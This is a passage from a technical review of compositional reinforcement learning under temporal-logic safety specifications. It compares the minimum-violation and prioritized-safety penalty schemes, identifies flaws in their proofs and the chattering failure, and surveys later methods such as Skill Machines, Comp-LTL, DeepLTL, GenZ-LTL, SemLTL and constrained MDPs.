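Under both semantics, the agent takes the pure path from t5. No pure path exists from the start position, and there the two semantics lead to different paths. Minimum violation treats all unneeded labels alike, so the agent visits A once rather than B twice, even though the formula mentions A but not B. On this grid, "C" and "C and not A" are therefore still the same task under minimum violation, as they were in 2020. Unlike in 2020, the agent tries to avoid every region it doesn't need, even when the user has asked only for C. Only prioritized safety gives "not A" the meaning that most users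 probably intend.

### A ladder of penalties

To produce these paths, Leahy and colleagues change the rewards. The agent still learns an extended value function. An ordinary step has a small penalty, and each more serious event has a penalty larger by a factor C_p, the penalty multiplier (which the 2024 paper writes as η). With an ordinary step at −0.1, the levels are:

| Event | Size | C_p = 20 | C_p = 50 |
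|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | R_step | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bad step: into a region other than the target | C_p · R_step | −2 | −5 |
| Worst step: into a region that a negated task rules out | C_p² · R_step | −40 | −250 |
| Bad termination: ending in the target when the task doesn't want it | C_p² · R_step | −40 | −250 |
| Worst termination: ending anywhere other than the target | C_p³ · R_step | −800 | −12,500 |

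The agent earns a positive reward, R_goal, if it ends in the target and that region is desirable for the task. The penalty for worst termination has the same purpose as the large penalty in the 2020 algebra, and the penalty for bad termination marks the regions that are undesirable for the task.

A task such as "C" uses every reward level except the worst-step penalty. For prioritized safety, the agent also learns negated tasks such as "not A", which give R_goal for ending in any target outside A and the worst-step penalty for passing through A.

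The published reward rule needs a small correction. It applies the bad-step penalty whenever the next state is not the target and the episode continues, which would include empty cells. Every move before the target would then carry a penalty of 2, and the agent would take the shortest path. In the proofs, empty cells carry only the ordinary penalty, so the bad-step penalty must be meant for labelled states only.

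Suppose an agent with the task "C and not A" has two routes to C. The short one has 5 ordinary steps and 1 step in A, and the long one has 10 ordinary steps and 2 steps in B. Leaving out R_goal, which is the same for both, the scores with C_p = 20 are:

| Route | Minimum violation | Prioritized safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary steps, 1 in A | −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 | −0.5 − 40 = −40.5 |
| 10 ordinary steps, 2 in B | −1 − 4 = −5.0 | −1 − 4 = −5.0 |

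Under minimum violation the agent takes the short route through A. Under prioritized safety it takes the long one.

### C_p as a limit on detours

A third route has 40 ordinary steps and crosses no regions. It is a pure path, so both definitions rank it above the other two. But it scores −4.0, while the route through A scores −2.5 under minimum violation with C_p = 20, so the agent goes through A. With C_p = 50, the route through A scores −0.5 − 5 = −5.5, and the agent takes the pure path. The agent's choice changes at C_p = 35 because the pure path has 35 more ordinary steps than the route through A.

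C_p is therefore the number of extra ordinary steps the agent will accept to avoid one bad step. For the theorems to hold, it must be at least the length of the longest detour the agent might need. Leahy and colleagues define this length by finding, for every pair of regions, the shortest path between them that crosses as few regions as possible with a given label, or without it, and taking the longest of these paths.

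A learning agent isn't given these lengths, so Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating C_p from experience, setting it very high, or choosing it by a rule of thumb. A very high value slows learning, and they report that a smaller one often works just as well in practice. Users may also prefer a smaller value, since few people would send a robot on a 40-step detour to avoid one harmless room. C_p lets them set how long a detour is acceptable.

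Under prioritized safety, one step in A carries the same penalty as C_p steps in B. With C_p = 20, a route that avoids A but has 25 steps in B scores below −50, so the agent would take the route through A, which scores −40.5. The penalties reproduce a lexicographic order only while the number of violations at each level stays below C_p.

The theorems also assume that actions are deterministic. Leahy and colleagues write that this assumption is easy to relax in practice, but the priorities are then no longer strict. If an action has a 1% chance of taking the agent into A, the expected penalty is 0.4, the same as four ordinary steps. The agent would accept this risk to save five steps, although a strict priority for avoiding A would rule it out.

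### Why the penalties favour paths with fewer violations

The preprint has four theorems about tasks with a finite set of actions. Theorem 1 states that the rewards for ordinary tasks produce minimum-violation paths, and Theorem 2 that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" preserve this. Theorems 3 and 4 make similar statements about prioritized safety, except that Theorem 4 leaves out "not" and needs an extra assumption. (The 2024 paper gives each of the three rules its own theorem, so its numbering differs after the first.)

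The proof of Theorem 1 uses the total reward without discounting. For a path that ends in a wanted target after u ordinary steps and b bad steps, the total is

R = R_goal + R_step · (u + C_p · b).

If the target is unwanted, C_p² · R_step replaces R_goal. The proof assumes that C_p is at least as large as the number of steps in any optimal path. With C_p = 20 and R_step = −0.1, it goes like this:

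1. A pure path has at most 20 steps, so its penalties add up to at most 2. One bad step already costs 2, and the agent then needs at least one more step to reach the target. The pure path therefore has the higher total.
2. Next, compare a path that has b bad steps with one that has b + 1. The additional bad step costs 2. The path with fewer bad steps can have at most 19 more ordinary steps than the other, which cost 1.9, so it still has the higher total. (Leahy and colleagues only write that "the same logic holds" for the lower levels, but the theorem needs this comparison.)
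3. The agent might also give up and end in a region that the task doesn't want. This costs 40, plus at least one step to get there. Even a successful path made up entirely of bad steps has penalties of at most 20 · 2 = 40, and it also earns R_goal. Giving up is therefore always worse.

Theorem 3 follows in the same way. Under the negated task, one step in A has a penalty of 40, the same as 20 bad steps, and no optimal path can contain more than 20 bad steps. Both versions of the paper print the proof's main inequality backwards, but the conclusion they draw from it is correct.

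### Steps or regions

There is a gap between this proof and the definition it is meant to support. The proof compares numbers of bad steps, while the definition compares numbers of labels, and a region produces only one label no matter how many steps the agent spends in it. The two counts agree if every region is a single cell, like the objects in the video game that Leahy and colleagues use for some of their tests. On the ten-cell grid, they disagree:

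| | Low road | High road |
|---|---|---|
| Labels before C | 1 | 2 |
| Total penalty if every step in a region costs 2 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| Total penalty if only entering a region costs 2 | −2.3 | −4.4 |

The low road is the minimum-violation path by definition. But if the agent incurs the penalty at every step, the three cells of A carry a larger total penalty than the two cells of B, so it takes the high road. Increasing C_p doesn't change this, because three penalties exceed two at any value of C_p. Theorem 1 is therefore true if the penalty applies once per region entered, but false if it applies at every step.

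It isn't clear whether Leahy and colleagues meant to penalize every step in an undesired region or only the entry into it. Their reward rule depends on where the next state is, which suggests a penalty for every step. But the formula in their proof counts states that "produce an undesired label", and by their convention only the first state in a region produces a label. An illustration in both versions shows two paths with the same list of labels, although one spends two steps in a region and the other only one. The definitions treat these paths as equally good on violations, but a penalty per step would not.

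The fix is to penalize the agent only when it moves into a state whose label is non-empty and differs from the label of the state it just left. The reward function already takes both states as inputs, so the agent needs no extra memory.

A penalty for each step in A is also reasonable, but it belongs to a different definition, similar to the 2013 planners' level of unsafety. An agent with this penalty leaves A as quickly as it can. With a penalty for entering, an agent already in A can wander there with no penalty beyond the ordinary rate, and an agent that starts in A incurs no penalty for the region, because the first label on a path always counts as empty. The calculations below use the penalty for entering because it matches the published definitions.

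### Why only minimum violation keeps the rule for "not"

Under minimum violation, the penalties along a path depend on the target and the regions crossed, but not on the task. An agent with target C incurs a penalty of 2 for entering A whether its task is "C", "A" or "not A". The best path to each target is therefore the same in every task, and only the reward at the end differs. The 2020 algebra requires this structure, so it still works with the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or", and subtraction for "not".

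In the proof for "and", the two value functions agree on a region that satisfies both tasks, because the path and the final reward are the same, so taking the minimum changes nothing. If a region fails at least one task, that task's value includes the penalty of 40 for bad termination, and so does the minimum. The agent therefore goes to the region that satisfies both tasks and has the lowest penalties on the way.

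It also follows that, as in the 2020 algebra, the value functions for "everything" and "nothing" are enough.

Prioritized safety breaks this structure, because "not A" now has a penalty of 40 for entering A and the other tasks don't. The following values are for an agent at the start of the grid with target C, with C_p = 20 and R_goal = 2:

| First move | Task "C" | "Not A" by subtraction | "Not A" learned separately | "C and not A", minimum violation | "C and not A", prioritized safety |
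|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into A | −0.3 | −0.3 | −38.3 | −0.3 | −38.3 |
| Up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −0.5 | −2.4 |

The last two columns are the minimum of the values for "C" and for the relevant version of "not A". Under minimum violation, the agent moves right and takes the low road. Under prioritized safety, it moves up and takes the high road. (In the task "C", moving up has a value of −0.5 because the agent would come straight back down and take the low road.)

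Subtraction can't produce the values −38.3 and −2.4. It starts from the "everything", "nothing" and "A" tasks, and in all three the best path to C is the low road. None of them stores the penalty for taking the high road, or how much of a path's penalty comes from A, so the agent has to learn "not A" as a separate task.

Since there is no general rule for "not", a program must first rewrite the user's formula in negation normal form, where "not" appears only in front of single propositions. For example, ¬(A ∨ B) becomes ¬A ∧ ¬B. Every Boolean formula has such a form. The agent can then combine the learned tasks and negated tasks with the minimum and the maximum.

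As a result, two formulas with the same logical meaning can lead to different behaviour. "A or not A" is always true, so C ∧ (A ∨ ¬A) is equivalent to C. Under the task "C", the agent takes the low road. For the longer formula, the maximum of the values for "A" and "not A" is −38.3 for moving right and −2.4 for moving up, because C fails the task "A". Taking the minimum with the values for "C" leaves these numbers unchanged, so the agent takes the high road. A program that simplifies formulas before giving them to the agent could therefore accidentally remove a safety requirement such as "not A".

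### When the guarantee for prioritized safety holds

Theorem 4 states that "and" and "or" preserve prioritized safety if either the formula uses only one negated task at a time or the agent has stored extra paths for the regions it may need to cross. Otherwise, two negated tasks may call for different routes to the same target, and the combined policy can chatter, moving the agent back and forth forever.

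The single negated task in the first condition can itself be a combination, such as "not A and not B", if the agent has learned it beforehand. There are seven such combinations to learn with three propositions and 1,023 with ten. Leahy and colleagues point out that a user often knows in advance which safety requirements might come up. The truck, for example, needs only one. If a requirement applies to every task, a designer can build it into all of them during training.

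The proof also requires that there is a path that avoids every forbidden region. If there is no such path, the definition doesn't apply, and the agent's behaviour depends on the penalties. Suppose a wall on the grid separates t2 from t3, so that every route to C crosses A, and the agent at the start has the task "C and not A". It can enter A once and continue to C, with a value of −38.3, or end its episode in the left-hand B, which is not a goal of the task, with a value of −40.2. It goes to C because that value is higher. If the penalty for each step in A were 40, the best route to C would need at least two such steps and have a value of −80.3, so the agent would stop in B.

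The result is so sensitive because entering a forbidden region and ending in an unwanted one have the same penalty, C_p² · R_step. The preprint warns that a prioritized-safety path "may sacrifice reachability in order to satisfy safety goals", which fits the version where the agent stops in B. To consistently get one outcome or the other, a designer would have to put the two penalties on different levels.

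Leahy and colleagues also extend the rules to continuous actions, such as the force on a simulated robot. An agent can't compare infinitely many actions, so for each target it considers only those that its stored policies output. For "and", it follows the policy with the lower value, and for "or", the one with the higher value. They write that negation "cannot be computed directly" for continuous actions, and they train negated tasks separately even under minimum violation. The exact theory doesn't require this separate training, because a task and its negation have the same best path to each target. The agent could reuse the stored action and apply subtraction only to the value.

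### Where the two definitions came from

The names "minimum violation" and "prioritized safety" both appear in the earlier literature on robot planning, but neither version of the paper by Leahy and colleagues cites the 2013 planners or the 2020 paper on prioritized safety specifications. Both versions give temporal logic planning in general as the inspiration and refer readers to a 2017 textbook by Belta, Yordanov and Gol.

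Their reasoning starts from the automaton. To move it to the next state, the agent must make a certain Boolean formula true. If it makes a different formula true first, the automaton may take an unintended transition. In the automaton for F C ∧ G ¬A, for example, crossing A on the way to C leads to the trap state. An agent that produces no unneeded labels can't set off such a transition, so a pure path is the safest choice when the later formula is unknown during training.

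This is a good argument for pure paths but a weaker one for minimum violation. On the ten-cell grid, the minimum-violation path is the low road, which leads the automaton into its trap. The high road has more labels, but the automaton ignores B. Minimizing the number of labels leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong, but it ignores which labels matter to the formula. Prioritized safety avoids the trap here if someone tells the agent to treat A as forbidden.

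The three authors knew the planning literature. They had worked with Mingyu Cai and Cristian-Ioan Vasile on *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022), which appeared eight months before the preprint. That earlier paper cites the 2013 paper on safety rules and the published version of the 2020 paper that introduced prioritized safety specifications.

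That paper uses another meaning of minimum violation, based on a relaxed product like the one in Cai's 2021 work on soft constraints. A simulated car or quadrotor has to visit several regions, some of which may be enclosed by obstacles. A planner minimizes distance plus β times the violation, with β much larger than 1, and the agent then learns to follow the path in stages. In 50 random trials with 12 target regions each, the method always found a plan, while an earlier method that assumed a feasible task found none when obstacles enclosed a target. The large weight β works much like C_p, making one violation outweigh a long detour. But the task's goals can be violated too, so the robot may skip a region it can't reach.

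It is therefore plausible that the earlier planning work influenced the 2023 definitions, but there is no documented line of descent. The approaches share the idea that an agent should go on to its goal and break as few rules as possible. They differ in what they count and in how they rank it:

| Approach | What it counts | Ranking | Known model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tůmová and colleagues | formulas satisfied, each with a reward | set by the rewards | yes |
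| Reyes Castro and colleagues | time spent breaking each rule | priority classes, with weights inside each class | yes |
| Wongpiromsarn and colleagues | seconds in unsafe states, plus unsafe transitions | priority classes, with weights inside each class | yes |
| Minimum violation, Leahy and colleagues | regions entered | none | no |
| Prioritized safety, Leahy and colleagues | regions entered | negated regions first, then all others | no |

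The 2020 formalism can express both of the later definitions, at least when each region has only one proposition. Minimum violation corresponds to a single priority class with an equally weighted "do not enter" rule for every region that the task doesn't need. Prioritized safety corresponds to two such classes, with the negated regions in the higher one. In both cases, path length breaks ties. The 2020 planner doesn't offer a way to learn these behaviours without a model and then combine them for a new formula. It searches for a new path each time, so it never has to reconcile two conflicting stored policies.

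## Failures, experiments and longer tasks, from 2023

Under prioritized safety, a formula with two negated tasks, such as "C and not A and not B", can make an agent chatter, moving back and forth forever. In an appendix to the preprint, Leahy and colleagues attribute this to the extended value function, which encodes only the task's own best path for each target. The value of any other move usually reflects an immediate return to that path, so it gives little information about where else the move could lead.

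### How chattering happens

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads through A to C, and another through B to C. The third leads to an empty hallway cell, and from there through two harmless regions, D and E, to C. Only the third route keeps out of both A and B. With the same penalties as before (0.1 for an ordinary step, 2 for an unneeded region and 40 for a forbidden one) and a reward of 2 for ending in C, the agent has these values for the target C:

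| Move | "Not A" | "Not B" | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, into A | −38.1 | −0.1 | −38.1 |
| Junction, into B | −0.1 | −38.1 | −38.1 |
| Junction, to the hallway | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Hallway, on into D | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Hallway, back to the junction | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The values for the task "C" are never lower than these, so they don't affect the minimum. The agent then behaves as follows:

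1. At the junction, the minimum rules out the exits through A and B, so the agent moves to the hallway.
2. In the hallway, going back has a higher value than going on into D. Under "not A", the agent would go back to take the exit through B, and under "not B", to take the exit through A. These are different plans with the same value, so the minimum treats them as agreeing.
3. Back at the junction, the minimum rules out both exits again, and the agent returns to the hallway.

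The permitted route is worth −2.2 from the junction. Neither task stores that number there, because each has a better route of its own.

An agent with the same formula also gets stuck on the ten-cell grid, where every path to C goes through A or B. At the start, moving right has a combined value of −38.3 and moving up has −2.4, so the agent moves up to t1. There, pushing against the wall has a value of −2.4, going back down has −2.5 and entering B has −40.3, so the agent pushes against the wall forever.

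### Two remedies and their cost

The first remedy is to train each safety constraint in advance as a single task. If the agent has learned "not A and not B" together, moving from the junction to the hallway has a value of −2.2. In the hallway, going on has a value of −2.1 and going back −2.3, so the agent continues to C. The user can still add "and C" at run time. For target C, the task "C" has the same penalties as the safety constraint except those for forbidden regions, so its values are never lower, and the minimum of the two is the safety constraint's value.

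The second remedy is to store more paths. The value function takes one more input, a set of regions that the agent may cross at a smaller penalty. Suppose the agent has stored values for the set {D, E}, and the penalty for crossing these regions is no larger than for an ordinary step. The third exit then has a value of 1.6 under both negated tasks, higher than any other exit, so the agent takes it.

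The table of values grows in proportion to the number of stored sets. Covering every possible arrangement takes 2^|G| sets for |G| regions, which is 16 for the four regions of the grid and about a million for 20. Leahy and colleagues recommend this remedy only when the designer knows that a few crossings will be enough. They also warn that chattering can still occur under either remedy if every path enters a forbidden region.

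Their grid examples used neither remedy and did not chatter, so they conclude that prioritized safety often works without either remedy, though the preprint doesn't measure how often. The 2024 version by Leahy and colleagues adds experiments on the problem and both remedies.

### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, an agent chooses between the actions given by its stored policies. When tasks are joined by "and", it takes the action with the lower value. Under minimum violation, this does not make the result worse, because the best paths to a given target are the same for every task.

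Under prioritized safety, the policies for two negated tasks may conflict. At the junction, the policy for "not A" moves toward B and the policy for "not B" moves toward A, each with a value of −0.1, and neither moves toward the hallway. The published rule breaks ties in favour of the first task, so the agent enters B, which the formula forbids. This is worse than chattering, which keeps the agent out of both regions.

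The rule works with a single negated task. At the start of the ten-cell grid, the policy for "C" gives a move right, with a value of −0.3, and the policy for "not A" gives a move up, with a value of −2.4. The agent takes the lower-valued action and follows the high road. This supports Leahy and colleagues' suggestion that their two remedies could extend the rule to prioritized safety, although their theorem covers only minimum violation.

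### Priorities when actions can fail

Leahy and colleagues claim that determinism is easy to relax. This is true of the learning algorithms, which also run when moves are random, but the rewards then no longer guarantee that the agent respects the priorities. If a shortcut past A carries a 1% risk of entering it, the expected penalty is 0.4. A safe detour of 10 extra steps adds a penalty of 1.0, so the agent takes the shortcut. It takes the detour only if the risk is above 2.5%.

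In general, the agent accepts a risk p to save n steps if p · C_p² is less than n. Raising C_p from 20 to 50 lowers the break-even risk for saving 10 steps from 2.5% to 0.4%, but the agent will still accept a small enough risk at any C_p. Small risks also add up, so an agent that takes the 1% shortcut 100 times has a 63% chance of entering A at least once.

A user might be happy with this trade-off, but C_p is a poor way to set it, because the same number determines how far the agent will walk to avoid a harmless room and how much risk it will take near a dangerous one. Lowering C_p to prevent excessive detours also makes the agent take more risk near dangerous rooms.

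Combining tasks creates a further problem, because the minimum reflects only the larger of two risks. Suppose a shortcut has a 2% risk of ending in A and a separate 2% risk of ending in B. The expected penalty is 0.02 · 40 + 0.02 · 2 = 0.84 under "not A", and the same under "not B". The minimum is therefore −0.84, so the agent prefers the shortcut to a detour with a penalty of 1.0. If the agent had learned "not A and not B" as one task, the shortcut's expected penalty would be 1.6 and the agent would take the detour. The preprint reports no tests with unreliable actions.

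### What the experiments measured

Leahy and colleagues demonstrated their method in three environments. One was a grid, where they used value iteration, which computes exact values from a known model. They used neural networks in the other two. A deep Q-network (DQN) learned from images of an item-collecting game used in earlier work on task composition. TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, controlled a simulated robot in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a physics environment with 96 distance-sensor readings.

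| Environment | Actions | Training steps | When penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, value iteration | four directions and "stay" | none, since the values were computed | from the start |
| Game, DQN | four directions | up to 2 million without penalties, up to 2 million with them, then 20,000–60,000 on crowded layouts | once the agent could reach its goals |
| Robot, TD3 | a force in two dimensions | up to 4 million on random layouts, then 1 million on the demonstration layout | from the start |

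Introducing penalties gradually in the game is a form of curriculum learning, in which training moves from easier to harder tasks. Without it, an agent that explores at random incurs so many penalties that it learns slowly. A curriculum had no apparent advantage for the robot.

The published results are mostly pictures of policies and sample paths, such as the robot going to the nearest sphere, or to the nearest sphere that isn't purple. Leahy and colleagues tried three learning rates and selected the best policies from four random seeds, so the pictures show what the method can do but not how reliably. The robot also had a million extra training steps on the layout in the pictures. The preprint gives no success rates or counts of violations.

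The preprint also compares how training time grows with the number of tasks. Leahy and colleagues measured the number of steps until a policy's average reward stayed within 3% of the highest reward in training. They then multiplied this by the number of policies that each approach would need, so the totals are extrapolations. With five propositions there are 2³² Boolean tasks, or about 4.3 billion. The version of their method that requires the most training would need five ordinary tasks and 31 safety constraints. However, nobody would train billions of separate policies, so a single network that takes the formula as an input is a more realistic comparison.

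Bergeron and colleagues later measured how much training time the penalties added in the same game. Minimum-violation policies for three colours took 75 to 89 hours to train, compared with 53 to 66 hours for policies without the penalties, an average increase of 32%.

### Combined tasks as steps of a longer plan

Each transition of an automaton corresponds to a Boolean formula, so an agent can carry out a longer task by combining its stored skills differently at each stage.

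*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 2020 algebra and a different treatment of "not A". It extends the state with a record of which constraints the agent has broken during the current stage. On the ten-cell grid, this splits C into two targets, "C with A untouched", which the high road reaches, and "C after entering A", which the low road reaches. A ban on entering A then becomes a condition on where the path ends, which the algebra can already express.

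This also prevents the kind of chattering seen at the junction. "Not A" and "not B" select the same target, "C with A and B untouched", which has a single set of stored values. However, each constraint can double the number of states, so the number of states can again grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

For a new formula, the program builds a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for completing the task. It computes the value of each transition and, in each state of the machine, picks the most valuable one as the agent's next target. It treats transitions of value 0, which lead to failure, as constraints. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task if actions are deterministic and the agent can make every transition from every state of the environment. The second condition excludes the cases for which researchers developed minimum violation,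 such as reaching C on the grid without entering A or B.

The method was first tested in a simulated office, where an agent learned 11 basic skills in 100,000 steps. It could then carry out four delivery and patrol tasks without further training. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then coffee while people were in the office, and then visit four rooms and return to the first, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning failed to learn this task in 400,000 steps. The combined skills were close to optimal from the start, and some further Q-learning improved them where they fell short.

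In the item-collecting game, average returns over 100 runs were also close to optimal, but small errors in the skills added up and sometimes caused failures on the two tasks with the most difficult constraints. For a robot in a physics simulator, the main paper shows only sample paths.

The method also plans greedily. It chooses the best way to complete the current stage, even if that leaves the agent in a bad position for the next one.

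### Comp-LTL

*Comp-LTL* uses the minimum-violation policies of Leahy and colleagues as its skills. The policies need no model of how actions work, but the planner needs a map of the regions. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It turns the map into a graph with one node for each region, including the empty areas, and links neighbouring regions.
2. It labels each link with the tasks that bring the agent closer to their goals along that link.
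3. It removes labels that don't reliably predict the agent's next region. For example, if a task could lead along two links, it keeps the label only on the link closer to the goal, or on neither if they tie.
4. It combines the graph with a Büchi automaton for the formula, searches for an accepting path, and runs the corresponding policies in order.

Bergeron and colleagues prove that the plans are sound, meaning that any plan the program finds will satisfy the formula. They don't prove that it finds a plan whenever one exists, and the ten-cell grid is a counterexample. For F C ∧ G ¬A, the agent needs to take the high road. The task "B" gets it to the left-hand B, but the program finds no plan because no skill then reliably takes the agent on to t3. The task "B" is already complete, "A" leads down into A, and "C" has two equally good routes, one of them through A.

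In tests with four formulas, *Comp-LTL* needed between 0.03 and 0.06 seconds to prepare for a new formula. Training a reward-machine agent from scratch took between 22 minutes and 8.5 hours. (The paper reports that formulas with "or" in their reward machines took 8.4% longer to train, but its own measurements show that they took 8.4 times longer.)

*Comp-LTL* satisfied all four formulas without collecting an unneeded object. When its skills were trained without penalties, the same planner collected one unneeded object and failed one formula. The reward-machine agent collected three unneeded objects, violated a ban on squares, and never learned the fourth formula with the default settings. Four formulas are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the penalties can affect a longer plan.

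### Switching between a fast and a safe skill

In *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, presented at a workshop in May 2026, Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall proposed storing two policies for each region, a direct one that takes the shortest path and a safe one that avoids every other labelled region, much like a pure path. The agent follows the direct policy until its next step would break a rule, then switches to the safe policy until the danger has passed. For longer tasks, their program, Safe-Comp, combines the map with a finite automaton and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the sequence of skills with the lowest total weight.

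In a nine-room grid, the agent had to reach the top right room without entering the top left one. The shortest permitted path was 25 steps long. The safe policy took 30 steps and the combination took 28. The combination isn't optimal because the agent switches only at the last moment.

The safe policy is less useful when no pure path exists. On the ten-cell grid, a policy that must avoid both A and B can't reach C, even if the user has ruled out only A. Chen and colleagues guarantee safety only where the safe policy is valid, and they ask designers to keep the regions to reach separate from the regions to avoid. They also assume deterministic actions and a fixed map.

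Their rule for "and" is worse than the one in the 2020 algebra. It adds the Q-values of the two goals, which ranks actions in the same order as the average that van Niekerk and colleagues used in 2019, so it has the same weakness. The evidence for the rule is a picture of a policy in one environment where the regions overlap.

### Agents trained on many formulas

Another approach is to train one network on thousands of random formulas and then give it a new formula as input. LTL2Action, an early example from 2021, feeds the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied into a neural network. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, 2024) instead pretrains a network to summarize finite automata.

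DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate published in 2025, uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton to list sequences that would satisfy the formula, each made up of labels to reach and labels to avoid. A second network estimates which sequence is most feasible, and the agent follows it.

These agents get their list of forbidden regions from the automaton. For F C ∧ G ¬A, the list contains A but not B, so an agent that follows it well takes the high road, and "not A" doesn't have to be trained as a separate task. Unlike with the composition methods, there is no proof that these agents will satisfy a new formula.

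Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that an agent should see only the next step of the plan. Their agent, GenZ-LTL, receives one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. It treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of subtracting a penalty. If its sensors allow, it also merges the readings for all forbidden colours into one and discards those for irrelevant colours, so the network has the same two inputs, "reach" and "avoid", however many colours there are.

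They compared success rates in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters, and ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot moves between coloured zones. Each group below contains four formulas:

| Tasks | LTL2Action | Automata embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier formulas | 62% | 90% | 87% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, more complex formulas | 24% | 82% | 76% | 95% |
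| ZoneEnv, earlier formulas | 57% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, more complex formulas | 12% | 70% | 87% | 98% |

The gap in safety was larger on endless tasks. On three such tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL broke the safety rule in 3–7% of runs and DeepLTL in 13–39%. Guo and colleagues attribute the results partly to the hard constraint and partly to the short inputs, since the agent has already practised each step of a long formula separately.

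However, an agent that sees only the next step can't prepare for the one after it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two rooms that an agent can enter only by one-way conveyor belts. Both rooms contain a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is to get a parcel and then one particular tool. An agent that knows only "get a parcel" has to guess which room to enter, so it succeeds at most half the time if the task is equally likely to require either tool.

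The SemLTL agent receives a numerical summary of the whole remaining task. One part measures how each label would change the formula's "trueness". To calculate trueness, the program replaces each temporal part of the formula with a true-or-false variable and finds the share of combinations that make the formula true. For F C ∧ G ¬A, the share is 1 in 4. Entering C leaves only G ¬A and raises the share to 1 in 2, while entering A lowers it to 0. Another part of the summary indicates which labels will matter after the next one. Given this information, the agent learned to choose the right room.

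SemLTL also builds the automaton only as it needs it, whereas DeepLTL first builds all of it and lists its accepting paths. This matters most for large formulas:

| Tasks | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small formulas | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, long formulas with one label always forbidden | 1,072 | 12% | no action within 10 minutes | 91% |
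| ZoneEnv, small formulas | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| ZoneEnv, long formulas with one label always forbidden | 1,162 | 39% | no action within 10 minutes | 79% |

On the long formulas, SemLTL built about seven automaton states per run. On small formulas, it had no clear advantage over DeepLTL.

Abate and colleagues did not test GenZ-LTL, so there is no direct comparison of the two newest agents. The two agents' results are compatible, because an agent in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv can usually recover from a poor route, while an agent on a conveyor belt can't. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving a task one step at a time can miss a solution.

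Neither agent has an equivalent of minimum violation. If GenZ-LTL can't complete a step within a time limit, it tries another step that the automaton permits, and it reports failure when none is left. On the ten-cell grid with A and B both forbidden, it should therefore keep out of both and then report failure. SemLTL earns rewards only for visits to accepting states, so when every route breaks the formula, its rewards don't favor a route through one forbidden region over a route through two.

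## Constraints, shields and ordered objectives compared with penalties

Guo and colleagues treated avoidance as a hard constraint, as is common in safe reinforcement learning. This branch of reinforcement learning keeps the task and the rule separate instead of adding them into one score. Its methods differ most in what the agent does when it can't complete the task without breaking the rule.

### Limits on expected cost

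The oldest of these methods is the constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 textbook by Eitan Altman. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit d on the total cost. The agent must

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. Learning algorithms usually combine the two in the Lagrangian,

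L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ acts as a price for each unit of cost. If it stays fixed, this is an ordinary penalty, but here the algorithm adjusts it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C(π) − d)), with a small step size α.

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

A problem with a limit on cost can have a best policy that no fixed penalty would make the agent prefer. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the second has neither. The limit on expected cost is 0.5. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best choice is p = 0.5. If a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost replaces the limit, the agent maximizes p · (1 − λ). For λ below 1, the best p is 1, which exceeds the limit. For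 λ above 1, the best p is 0, which earns no reward. At λ = 1, every p has the same score, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.5.

Adjusting λ helps only partly. An agent that always takes the better action takes the first while λ is below 1, which pushes λ up, and the second once λ is above 1, which brings it down again. Over training it takes each action about half the time, but at any given moment its policy is to always take the same one. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, solve this by finding a multiplier on each side of the switch and mixing the two resulting policies.

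Most later algorithms improve a random policy by small gradient steps. Constrained policy optimization, published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, aims to keep the predicted cost within the limit at each step. PPO-Lagrangian adds the adjustable multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restricts how much one update can change the policy. In the example, a random policy can represent p = 0.5 but may not settle there. Training raises p while λ is below 1 and raises λ while p is above 0.5, so each overshoots and the two can oscillate around the solution.

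The limit also applies only to the average. In the example, the agent incurs the full cost in half of its episodes, and the constraint permits this. On the ten-cell grid, suppose reaching C has a reward of 1, entering any region of A or B has a cost of 1, and the limit is again 0.5. Every route to C has a cost of at least 1, so the best policy takes the low road half the time and otherwise stays at the start. A minimum-violation agent would take the low road every time. With a limit of 0, the constrained agent never leaves the start. If the designer instead requires the agent to reach C and also sets the limit to 0, no policy satisfies both requirements, and the multiplier grows until it reaches the maximum the designer has set.

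### From a formula to a cost

A program can use a temporal formula as a constraint by running its automaton alongside the agent and assigning a cost to bad transitions. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 only when the automaton first enters the trap state, and costs are not discounted, the expected cost equals the probability of breaking the rule. Limiting the expected cost to 0.1 then requires the agent to obey the rule with probability at least 0.9.

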